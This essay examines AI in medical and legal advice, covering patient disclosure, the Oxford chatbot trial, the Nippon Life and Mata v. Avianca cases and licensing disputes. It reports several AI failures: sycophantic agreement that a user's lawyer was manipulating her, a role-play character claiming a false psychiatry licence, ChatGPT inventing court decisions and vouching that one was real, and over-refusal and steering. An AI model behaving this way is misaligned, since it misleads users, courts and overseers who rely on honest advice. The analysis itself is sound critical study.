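*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) also bases disclosure on the tool's role. A hospital need not tell each patient that software corrected the grammar in a letter, but a doctor should tell a patient when AI has estimated her personal risk or ranked her options. This seems a better rule than telling patients everything or nothing. It would still leave doctors with hard cases, such as an LLM summary of a patient's record that recommends no treatment but omits an allergy, and so may determine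 which treatment the patient gets.

### Autonomy

The last of the four arguments is that undisclosed AI threatens shared decision-making. An AI system may contain values the patient doesn't share, as Watson for Oncology did. Hatherley's other example is DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses to keep blood sugar under control. Tight control increases the risk that blood sugar will fall dangerously low, and some patients would accept somewhat higher levels to avoid that. An AI system may also be opaque, and Bjerring and Busch think this leaves doctors unable to answer patients' "why" questions.

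Hatherley replies, as Di Nucci did, that the system only advises, and adds that textbooks contain values too. He considers the threat negligible if the doctor knows which values the system contains and deliberates responsibly with the patient. On opacity, he argues that telling the patient about the AI would not help the doctor explain its answer. If the doctor has no explanation, he thinks the mistake was to give the system so much influence.

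His point about opacity is convincing. But his argument depends heavily on the doctor knowing the system's values, and doctors often won't. They may have no way to learn the assumptions behind a threshold or ranking unless the manufacturer tells them. Where the doctor does know, mentioning AI adds little for a diabetic patient who lives alone and fears collapsing at night. She needs to hear that the recommended dose puts tight blood sugar control first, and that a lower dose would make a collapse less likely. Her doctor should tell her this whether the recommendation comes from a program, a textbook or the doctor's own habit.

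### Blame and deceit

Hatherley also thinks a duty to disclose could harm patients. A hospital that used an unreliable system could say it had warned them, and patients who signed would seem to have accepted the risk. Responsibility would then shift away from the people able to test, repair or withdraw the system. Disclosure could also make careless use seem acceptable, because the doctor would appear to have done everything required.

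He gives no example of this happening with medical AI, but the worry is plausible, since disclosure made the advice worse in the coin-jar experiment. Patients don't seem to accept any such transfer of responsibility. The patients Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed in Liège consistently held the doctor responsible and found an AI's mistake harder to accept than a doctor's.

This worry is a good reason not to treat telling patients about AI as a waiver of liability. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026), a review that favours telling patients when AI meaningfully influences their care, says that consent is not a liability waiver. A hospital can tell patients that it uses a system and still be fully responsible for choosing and testing it. Hatherley's objection would be stronger if telling patients necessarily reduced that responsibility, but he doesn't show that it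 does.

His article also leaves out a reason for disclosure that the Duke study reveals. He discusses AI that informs a doctor's judgement, but when AI writes the message, the doctor's name at the bottom suggests that the doctor wrote it, and patients seem to believe it. Frank Ursin and colleagues have argued that failing to disclose medical AI may be a form of deceit. This is an exaggeration for most advisory systems, because few patients assume that their doctor consulted nothing. It is much closer to the truth for a personal letter that the doctor didn't write, and a doctor who used AI but denies it when a patient asks is lying.

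Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, warn that patients may interpret secrecy in healthcare as arrogant, paternalistic or self-interested. A hospital should therefore consider how patients will feel if they later learn that AI was used, though this doesn't prove that staying silent is always wrong. A legislature may also require notice simply because most citizens want it, as several now do, even if a doctor who said nothing would not have wronged anyone.

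### When lower trust is a correction

If patients trust a doctor less after hearing that she used AI, their judgement may have improved or got worse. It improves if their confidence moves closer to how reliable the advice is. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone. With an AI system, she is right 88% of the time for most patients, but only 70% of the time for a group that its developers hardly tested it on. Every patient starts out believing she is right 80% of the time and lowers this to 75% on hearing about the AI.

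| Patient | Real accuracy with AI | Error in belief before notice | Error in belief after notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 88% | 8 points too low | 13 points too low |
| Under-tested group | 70% | 10 points too high | 5 points too high |

The same notice has introduced an error into most patients' estimates and corrected the estimates of the rest. A patient can't tell from the notice which group she is in. Disclosing performance could raise the estimate of a patient in the first group to 88% and lower that of a patient in the second to 70%.

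The reactions in the Duke study were partly mistaken. An AI label lowered satisfaction with the same text, even though doctors had checked all the AI's replies. A patient who doubted what the reply said about her side effects because of the label would have been wrong. But a patient who had felt cared for because she thought her doctor had written the reply would have learned from the label that the doctor hadn't, and she would be entitled to feel a little less cared for.

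Telling patients that AI was used can also make them trust its advice too much. Bracic's participants were much more likely to choose a visit with a clinician present, and a hospital could truthfully reassure its patients that a doctor reviews everything the AI produces. Patients might take this to mean that the doctor catches the AI's mistakes, but physicians in the CORA experiment often gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one. To judge how much the review helps, a patient would need to know how often doctors at her hospital are right with and without the system, for people like her. If the hospital has never tested the system on people like her, it should tell her so, and she would be right to trust the advice less.

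## Chatbots that advise the public directly: the Oxford trial

A hospital can tell its patients that a doctor reviews what its AI produces, but no doctor reviews what a chatbot tells someone at home who asks about chest pain. About a third of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to a 2026 poll by the health research group KFF, cited in TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether medical advice from chatbots helps people decide what to do.

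### The trial

The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios describing a patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and imagined being that patient. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

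The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each talked to a different LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group produced 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares the models' answers with what came up in their conversations with participants.

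| Model | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants' final answers were much worse. Whichever model they used, they named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well at choosing a course of action but significantly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. If chatbot users named one a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47% of the time.

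On their project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with a search engine or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions. But the chatbots made no detectable difference to people's choice of action, which decides whether they go to hospital.

The models' 95% average for identifying conditions also slightly overstates their ability. An answer counted as right if it named any condition on the doctors' list, and the scoring didn't penalize wrong guesses, so longer lists had an advantage. The models alone averaged 56% on the course of action, where just one answer was right, so even participants who communicated with them perfectly would have received mediocre advice on what to do.

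### Where the conversations failed

Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter, but in the trial, participants decided what to tell the model. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. For instance, someone who reports a terrible headache may not think to add that it came on within seconds, the detail that suggests bleeding around the brain.

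The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with correct suggestions but added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In one conversation, the model gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were all in the UK. In the most alarming case, two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

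Participants then had to pick out what was useful. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added very little. Since wrong guesses did not lower the score, a participant who copied every condition in the conversation would have scored about twice as well as participants did.

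Some participants judged the advice by how it sounded. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which limited the advice the model could give. Lay people can check a chatbot, but few of these participants did. One held back some information to test the model's suggestions against it later, and a few steered the conversation away from a mistake.

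### Newer models and tests without people

All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests. They doubt that higher scores guarantee better results for users. Their evidence comes from testing the same models on 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions, taken from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model scored higher on these questions than its users did at naming conditions. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

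The researchers also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as the real participants did. In each scenario, the simulated patients usually either all chose the right course of action or all chose the wrong one, whereas the real participants varied. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would have badly overestimated how much it helps.

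Most of the later results come from tests of this kind, without real users. In HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 with marking schemes by doctors, GPT-4o scored 32% and OpenAI's later model o3 scored 60%. That is a large improvement in the written answers, but the test doesn't measure whether people can understand them and act on them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 written cases, varied in 16 ways. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. Like the models in the Oxford trial, these systems seem to be better at identifying what a problem might be than at rating how urgent it is. Researchers would have to repeat the Oxford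 trial with a current model to find out whether people now do better with a chatbot than without one.

### Nobody to check, nobody to ask

The physicians who tested CORA, the system that showed its sources, had already answered each question themselves, so they could compare its advice with their own answers. A member of the public often has no answer to start with. The rule for disagreement therefore applies differently, because the alternative to the chatbot is whatever else the person would have consulted. For most of the Oxford participants, this would have been a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Someone with a legal problem in a country where lawyers are expensive may have nothing comparable.

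A second difference, which the trial could not measure, is that a professional has to find out what the patient or client wants, while a chatbot usually answers the question it gets. A professional may also owe duties, such as confidentiality, that a chatbot company doesn't. Three doctors agreed on one right answer for each Oxford scenario, so a participant's aims could not affect the score. Many real questions don't have one right answer for everyone. For example, whether a parent with no childcare should spend the night in a hospital waiting room with a probably harmless pain depends partly on what she would be giving up, and a chatbot that never asks will give her the same advice it gives everybody else.

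### Taking the user's side

An American lawsuit describes a user who did have another adviser and disliked the advice. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) filed it against OpenAI in federal court in Illinois in March 2026. It concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who had sued Nippon over disability benefits. She settled in January 2024 and gave up any further claim, and the court permanently dismissed her case on 24 January.

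A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement had resulted from errors. He replied on 7 January 2025 that the case could not be reopened. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and its answer was that he was manipulating her emotionally. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied it in February, finding that she merely had "second thoughts" about the settlement. She then added Nippon to another lawsuit, in which she has filed 44 motions and similar requests, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. Nippon claims that she used ChatGPT to help write all of them. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for any of this.

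Dela Torre had a decent reason to want a second opinion, because her lawyer was answering a complaint about his own work. But she asked about his motives rather than the law. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* points out that the lawyer's legal advice was correct, and he could have been right even if he was dismissive.

Sycophancy is agreeing with users because they want agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Training models on users' ratings therefore tends to make them sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew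 an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

Agreement from such a system is weak evidence. Suppose a user's legal theory has a 30% chance of being right. A chatbot agrees with 95% of the right theories it hears and 80% of the wrong ones. After it agrees, the chance that the theory is right is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.80} \approx 34\%$$

The user has learned almost nothing but probably feels vindicated. If the chatbot agreed with only 20% of wrong theories, its agreement would raise the chance that the user's theory is right to 67%.

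### Four answers to one question

Suppose a woman in Dela Torre's position asks a chatbot on 7 January 2025 whether she can still reopen her case. She has new documents and thinks the insurer misled her. Under the federal rules, she must file a motion on either ground within a year of the dismissal, so she has 17 days left. Her chances are poor because courts rarely undo a settlement for someone who regrets it. Filing may also break the agreement.

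A chatbot could refuse and tell her to see a lawyer. This is good advice if she can find one within 17 days, but otherwise she may not learn about the deadline until it has passed.

It could hedge by saying that time limits depend on the court and the circumstances, that reopening a case can be difficult and that every situation is different. That would all be true, but she would still not know the date.

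If the chatbot's designers thought it best for her to move on, it could steer her that way by dwelling on the cost and stress of litigation and leaving out the deadline. She would probably move on without knowing that they had made a choice on her behalf.

Or it could answer plainly, giving her the date and the rule number so that she could confirm both with the court. It would say that her lawyer is probably right, that filing could breach the settlement, and that another lawyer could read the agreement before the 24th, and it would leave the decision to her.

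Steering is the clearest case of paternalism here, and the hardest to notice. Refusing is paternalistic if the aim is to protect her from a bad decision, but not if the aim is to protect the company from a lawsuit. Warning her that she might breach the settlement is not paternalistic, even if it changes her mind. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought a passer-by may stop a man who doesn't know that the bridge he is about to step on to is unsafe, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Mill thought that once the man knows about the danger, he should decide for himself whether to take the risk. A chatbot that states the risk and then helps also leaves the decision to her.

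Mill's rule covers harm to oneself, but a fortieth motion in a hopeless case also harms others. The insurer is paying lawyers to answer each motion, and other people are waiting for the judge's time. A chatbot that declined to draft the motion would be protecting them, and would not need to claim to know what was good for the user.

### When caution helps

Refusing is better than answering only if people then find something better. Suppose a chatbot gives the right deadline 90% of the time and a lawyer gives it 98% of the time, while people who ask nobody guess right half the time. Let $x$ be the share of refused users who go to a lawyer. Refusing leads to more correct deadlines when

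$$0.98x + 0.50(1-x) > 0.90$$

which requires $x$ to be above 83%. If only 40% would see a lawyer, refusing lowers the share with the right deadline from 90% to 69%. For a chatbot that is right only 60% of the time, refusing is better as soon as about 21% would see a lawyer. The argument between cautious and permissive designers is therefore partly about facts that neither side usually has: how accurate the model is with real users, and where those users would go instead.

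The best argument for caution in medical chatbots is that people tend to underestimate how serious their condition is, as participants did in every group of the Oxford trial. The chatbots in the trial did not noticeably push people towards more urgent care. A chatbot that recommended slightly more urgent care than its assessment supported would correct some of these mistakes, but it would also send more people to hospital unnecessarily, and users who didn't know about the adjustment couldn't take it into account. It would be better for the chatbot to give the reason for caution by saying that the condition is probably harmless but that a particular symptom would make it an emergency.

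Bad reassurance can cause severe harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a claim that dangerous advice from ChatGPT led a man to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The claim is unproven, but users cannot be expected to spot a mistake of this kind.

One argument against caution is that models have often refused harmless questions because they resembled harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this fault with 250 safe requests, and Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Someone asking about the maximum dose of a painkiller may be a carer filling a pill box, and a refusal leaves the carer to guess. Many people also cannot get a lawyer. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of court filings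 by people without a lawyer. Some of these people would otherwise have filed something worse, or nothing. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* accepts that the legal system fails the people who turn to chatbots, but argues that OpenAI met their need with a product it had not designed to serve them safely.

So neither refusing nor answering is always safe, and sycophancy complicates the choice. A frank answer about Dela Torre's chances would have been less cautious than a refusal and less harmful than the advice she allegedly got.

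### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's rules are called the Model Spec. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI told the model to give people information on legal, medical and financial matters without giving legally regulated advice, to keep disclaimers short, and to suggest seeing a professional where appropriate. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI added that the model should not flatter users or pursue its own agenda, which rules out steering users.

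It is hard to separate information from regulated advice in the case of the woman with 17 days left. The one-year limit is information, but telling her that it expires on 24 January applies the rule to her facts, which is much of what people pay lawyers for.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, favours plain answers more strongly. It says Claude should give frank advice that fits the person's situation rather than defensively cautious advice, and should avoid needless caveats and unasked-for moralising. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally respect the user's choice, though it may express concern. It should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. These documents state what the companies want, but the sycophancy experiments show that a model's behaviour can be far from that.

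The rules for users are stricter than the rules for models. Nippon Life says in its complaint that OpenAI changed its policies on 29 October 2025 to forbid using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. The version quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* covers legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI's 2023 policies already forbade tailored legal advice without a qualified reviewer, which weakens Nippon's claim that the change is a sign OpenAI had known about the problem. Forbidding users to ask for advice also does little to protect them if the model still gives it.

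### What disclaimers do

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of LLMs' answers to health questions in 2022 and in under 1% in 2025.

How much users lost depends on whether the disclaimers worked. A standard notice that the chatbot can make mistakes appears under good and bad answers alike, so at best it makes people less willing to follow either. In the earlier example, 80% of the advice is right, and people follow 70% of the right advice and reject 50% of the wrong, so their accuracy is 66%. If a notice makes them ten points less likely to follow any advice, their accuracy falls to 60%. If only 40% of the advice is right, the same notice raises accuracy from 58% to 60%. Such a notice helps only when the adviser is wrong more often than right. It may also have no effect,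 like the vague printed warning in Cain's experiment with misleading figures.

A warning about a particular answer works better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. In ordinary use, the benefit depends on the model expressing doubt when its answers are more likely to be wrong. One of the Oxford participants took a confident tone as a reason to believe an answer, and if a model sounds equally confident about everything, such a user can't tell from its tone which answers to trust.

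Companies can also use disclaimers as a legal defence. In the Nippon case, OpenAI argues that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. Hatherley feared that hospitals would use disclosure to shift blame to patients. A chatbot company has more opportunity to do this because there is no doctor to hold responsible.

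### Practising without a licence

American states forbid people to practise medicine or law without a licence. Two pending cases test whether the ban applies to a company whose chatbot gives medical or legal advice.

In the first, a state regulator objects to a false claim about qualifications. The Pennsylvania Department of State filed its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) against Character Technologies on 1 May, on behalf of the state's medical board. The company runs Character.AI, where users create characters and talk to them. An investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character raised the possibility of depression and offered an assessment. In answer to his questions, it claimed a degree from Imperial College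 London and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

Pennsylvania law forbids anyone but a doctor to practise medicine or to claim to be authorised to practise it, including by using a title. The board does not have to show that the advice was bad or that anyone was hurt. It asks the court to order the company to stop. The Shapiro Administration (the state governor's office) said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. The case was still open in August, when Nath, Quinn and Humphries (2026) wrote about it in *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks*.

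The defence that Emilie is fiction, on a site that advertises storytelling, applies best to a user who sets up a scene with a doctor and knows that no doctor is there. It is weaker when a user asks whether the doctor is licensed in their own state, because that user may have stopped playing. A false licence number does the most damage then, because it falsely answers one of the few questions a lay person can use to check an adviser.

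General-purpose chatbots seem less likely than role-playing characters to claim to be licensed doctors. The news organisation Spotlight PA described symptoms to ten popular chatbots for *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026). Characters on five role-playing sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers, in one case only after the reporter had told the character it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

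Nippon Life goes further and challenges the advice itself. As far as the complaint shows, ChatGPT never claimed to be Dela Torre's lawyer. Nippon relies on an Illinois law against practising law without a licence, which the state's courts have read to cover preparing court papers and giving clients any advice connected with the law. It also accuses OpenAI of inducing her to break the settlement and helping her abuse the courts. Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* reports that Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Nippon also wants an order that would stop ChatGPT from giving individuals legal advice.

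OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, that ChatGPT "is not a person" and works without any legal knowledge or skill. It added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so. Kalish finds the argument about legal knowledge hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim in the same case that ChatGPT advances access to justice, since a tool can hardly help people in court without something like legal knowledge. He also notes that Nippon did not use the more obvious statute, a 1917 Illinois law that forbids corporations to provide legal services. The case was still pending in early October 2026.

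Licensing laws are paternalistic, since they stop people from hiring an unlicensed adviser even if they know the risk. Kalish describes a less restrictive 1842 New Hampshire law that let any citizen over 21 practise law. Illinois was stricter, and its Supreme Court explained in 1841 that the rule protected the litigant against the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Nippon's reliance on such a rule is odd, because Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent. If the advice was as bad as the complaint alleges, Dela Torre's own losses include a lawyer she dismissed and a year of hopeless filings, but she would receive none of the money Nippon is asking for.

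The two cases would also affect users very differently. If Pennsylvania wins, companies will have to stop their chatbots from claiming licences, and users would lose nothing they could reasonably want. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a New York bill with the same aim, which would let affected users sue. If Nippon got the order it wants, ChatGPT might have to refuse the woman with 17 days left, even if its answer would have been accurate. To prevent what happened to Dela Torre without forcing such refusals, a court could instead consider whether OpenAI took reasonable care over how its product answers people who want someone to agree with them.

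## Lawyers who filed invented citations: Mata v. Avianca and after

Graciela Dela Torre had dismissed her lawyers before she began filing court papers drafted with ChatGPT. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in the federal court in Manhattan, two experienced lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Courts take invented citations more seriously when they come from a lawyer than from someone without one, because a lawyer is expected to check them.

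Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline. Steven Schwartz did the research and wrote the papers, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed them because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court.

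### Checking ChatGPT with ChatGPT

Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes the prompts Schwartz gave ChatGPT. The firm's research service gave Schwartz limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". He first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant", meaning that the bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing. It produced the argument but no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. In the prompts Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether the argument was right.

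ChatGPT gave Schwartz only summaries and excerpts. He looked for the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. LoDuca checked the brief for style, read none of the cases, and signed it under penalty of perjury on 1 March.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was going away. He then filed excerpts, which he credited to an unnamed "online database". Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The opinion starts with a claim over a man's death but later describes the claim as a different man's complaint about missing a flight.

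Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and received the answer that it was, and that it was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. In May he told the court that this answer had falsely reassured him. In June he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake.

Like a sycophantic chatbot's agreement, the answer was worthless whenever he asked, because ChatGPT could vouch for an invented case as readily as for a real one. A failed search is much better evidence. Suppose Schwartz thought that 80% of ChatGPT's cases were real, and that a full database would contain 99% of real cases. When his search for *Varghese* failed, the chance that it was real fell to

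$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.20} \approx 4\%$$

If his database held half of all federal cases, the chance would have fallen only to 67%. This fits his testimony that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. But he knew of free websites where anyone can look up a published decision, and by mid-April the other side and the judge had also searched without success.

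### An old duty and a new excuse

Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The lawyers had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certifies under this rule that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule would apply the same way if a trainee had invented the cases.

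LoDuca had relied on a colleague of more than 25 years, which is often sensible. But he knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court, and his signature was supposed to mean that he had made some inquiry of his own.

Castel had to find bad faith to impose these sanctions because he raised the matter himself. When an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that unreasonable conduct is enough. Castel found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by swearing to things he had made no attempt to check and by lying about the vacation. He found that Schwartz did so by concealing his failure to find *Varghese* and by claiming that ChatGPT merely "supplemented" his research, when it was the only source of his substantive arguments.

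Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. Castel added that the record would have looked quite different if the two lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's lawyers raised it.

### More cases and heavier sanctions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged, and does not count fake citations that no court discussed. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025. When the legal data company Vaquill (2026) downloaded it on 12 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases,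 1,492 of them American.

People without a lawyer were responsible for 885 of the American cases, and 587 involved a lawyer. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the date of the download. These figures can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Some of the rise may come from judges and opponents looking harder for it.

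Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that 933 of 2,203 matters in a public tracker involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. These errors are harder to catch than invented cases because a search for the case succeeds. Real but irrelevant passages similarly misled the physicians who tested CORA.

The table compares the penalty in *Mata* with some recent American ones. The details come from Vaquill, Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) and The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*.

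| Case | What the lawyers did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Filed six invented decisions and misled the judge about them | $5,000 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | Deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported | $110,204.38 |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (New York, 2026) | Filed fake cases three times, despite a warning | Client lost by default; lawyer owes $38,877.59 |
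| *Lnu v. Blanche* (federal appeals court, 2026) | Did not disclose AI use when correcting the errors | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| Stephen Aarons (New Mexico, 2026) | Filed invented police testimony in a murder appeal | $5,000, contempt and referral to a disciplinary board |

The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Aarons, whose client was appealing against a life sentence, gave ChatGPT the trial transcript and expected "a bulletproof summary". ChatGPT invented testimony, and Aarons would have had to read the transcript to find it, because checking his citations would not have exposed it.

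Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 lawyers' cases, and the median was $3,000. It found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587.

### England, and judges who made the same mistake

The English courts have also relied on existing duties. In *Ayinde*, a claim against the London borough of Haringey, Mr Justice Ritchie found five fictitious cases in the claimant's papers. The claimant's solicitors made things worse by calling them "minor citation errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that Ritchie could not determine whether AI had generated them. He still referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs.

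In June 2025 two senior judges considered *Ayinde* together with a case against Qatar National Bank. They decided the two lawyers should not face contempt proceedings. But they said heads of barristers' chambers and partners in law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties when using AI, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). Courts would ask about those measures in future cases.

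Lawyers kept filing fake citations after the ruling in *Mata*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on an invented ruling.

Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi who temporarily blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. The order cited a non-existent appeal decision and contained invented legislative text and statements from fictitious people. The judge said a law clerk had used AI and that the errors were "clerical". In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, cancelled a later injunction and ordered the case moved to another judge. A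 state judge in Oklahoma has admitted using ChatGPT for an order that cited two non-existent cases. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award for the same kind of error.

Rule 11 covers lawyers and people who represent themselves, but not judges. The losing side therefore has to find a judge's mistake and appeal, and a person without a lawyer may be unable to do either.

### What the American Bar Association asks of lawyers

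In July 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest national association of lawyers in the United States, issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules.

Robinson+Cole's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* explains that the duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. They need not become technical experts. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarises.

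Confidentiality is the duty most likely to require the client's consent. Some tools learn from what users type, so one client's secrets could appear in an answer to somebody else. Lawyers need informed consent before they put a client's information into such a tool. The ABA does not accept a standard sentence in the engagement letter as consent, because the lawyer must tell the client about the particular risk.

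The duty of candour to the court requires lawyers to check citations before filing and correct any false statement afterwards. The duty of supervision requires a firm's managers to set clear policies on AI and make sure staff follow them. At LoDuca's firm, such a policy would have needed to cover the lawyer who signed the filings as well as the one who wrote the prompts.

A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually spent. If AI cuts a ten-hour job to four hours, including checking, the client pays for four. Vaquill notes that lawyers may not charge a client for learning a tool they will use regularly.

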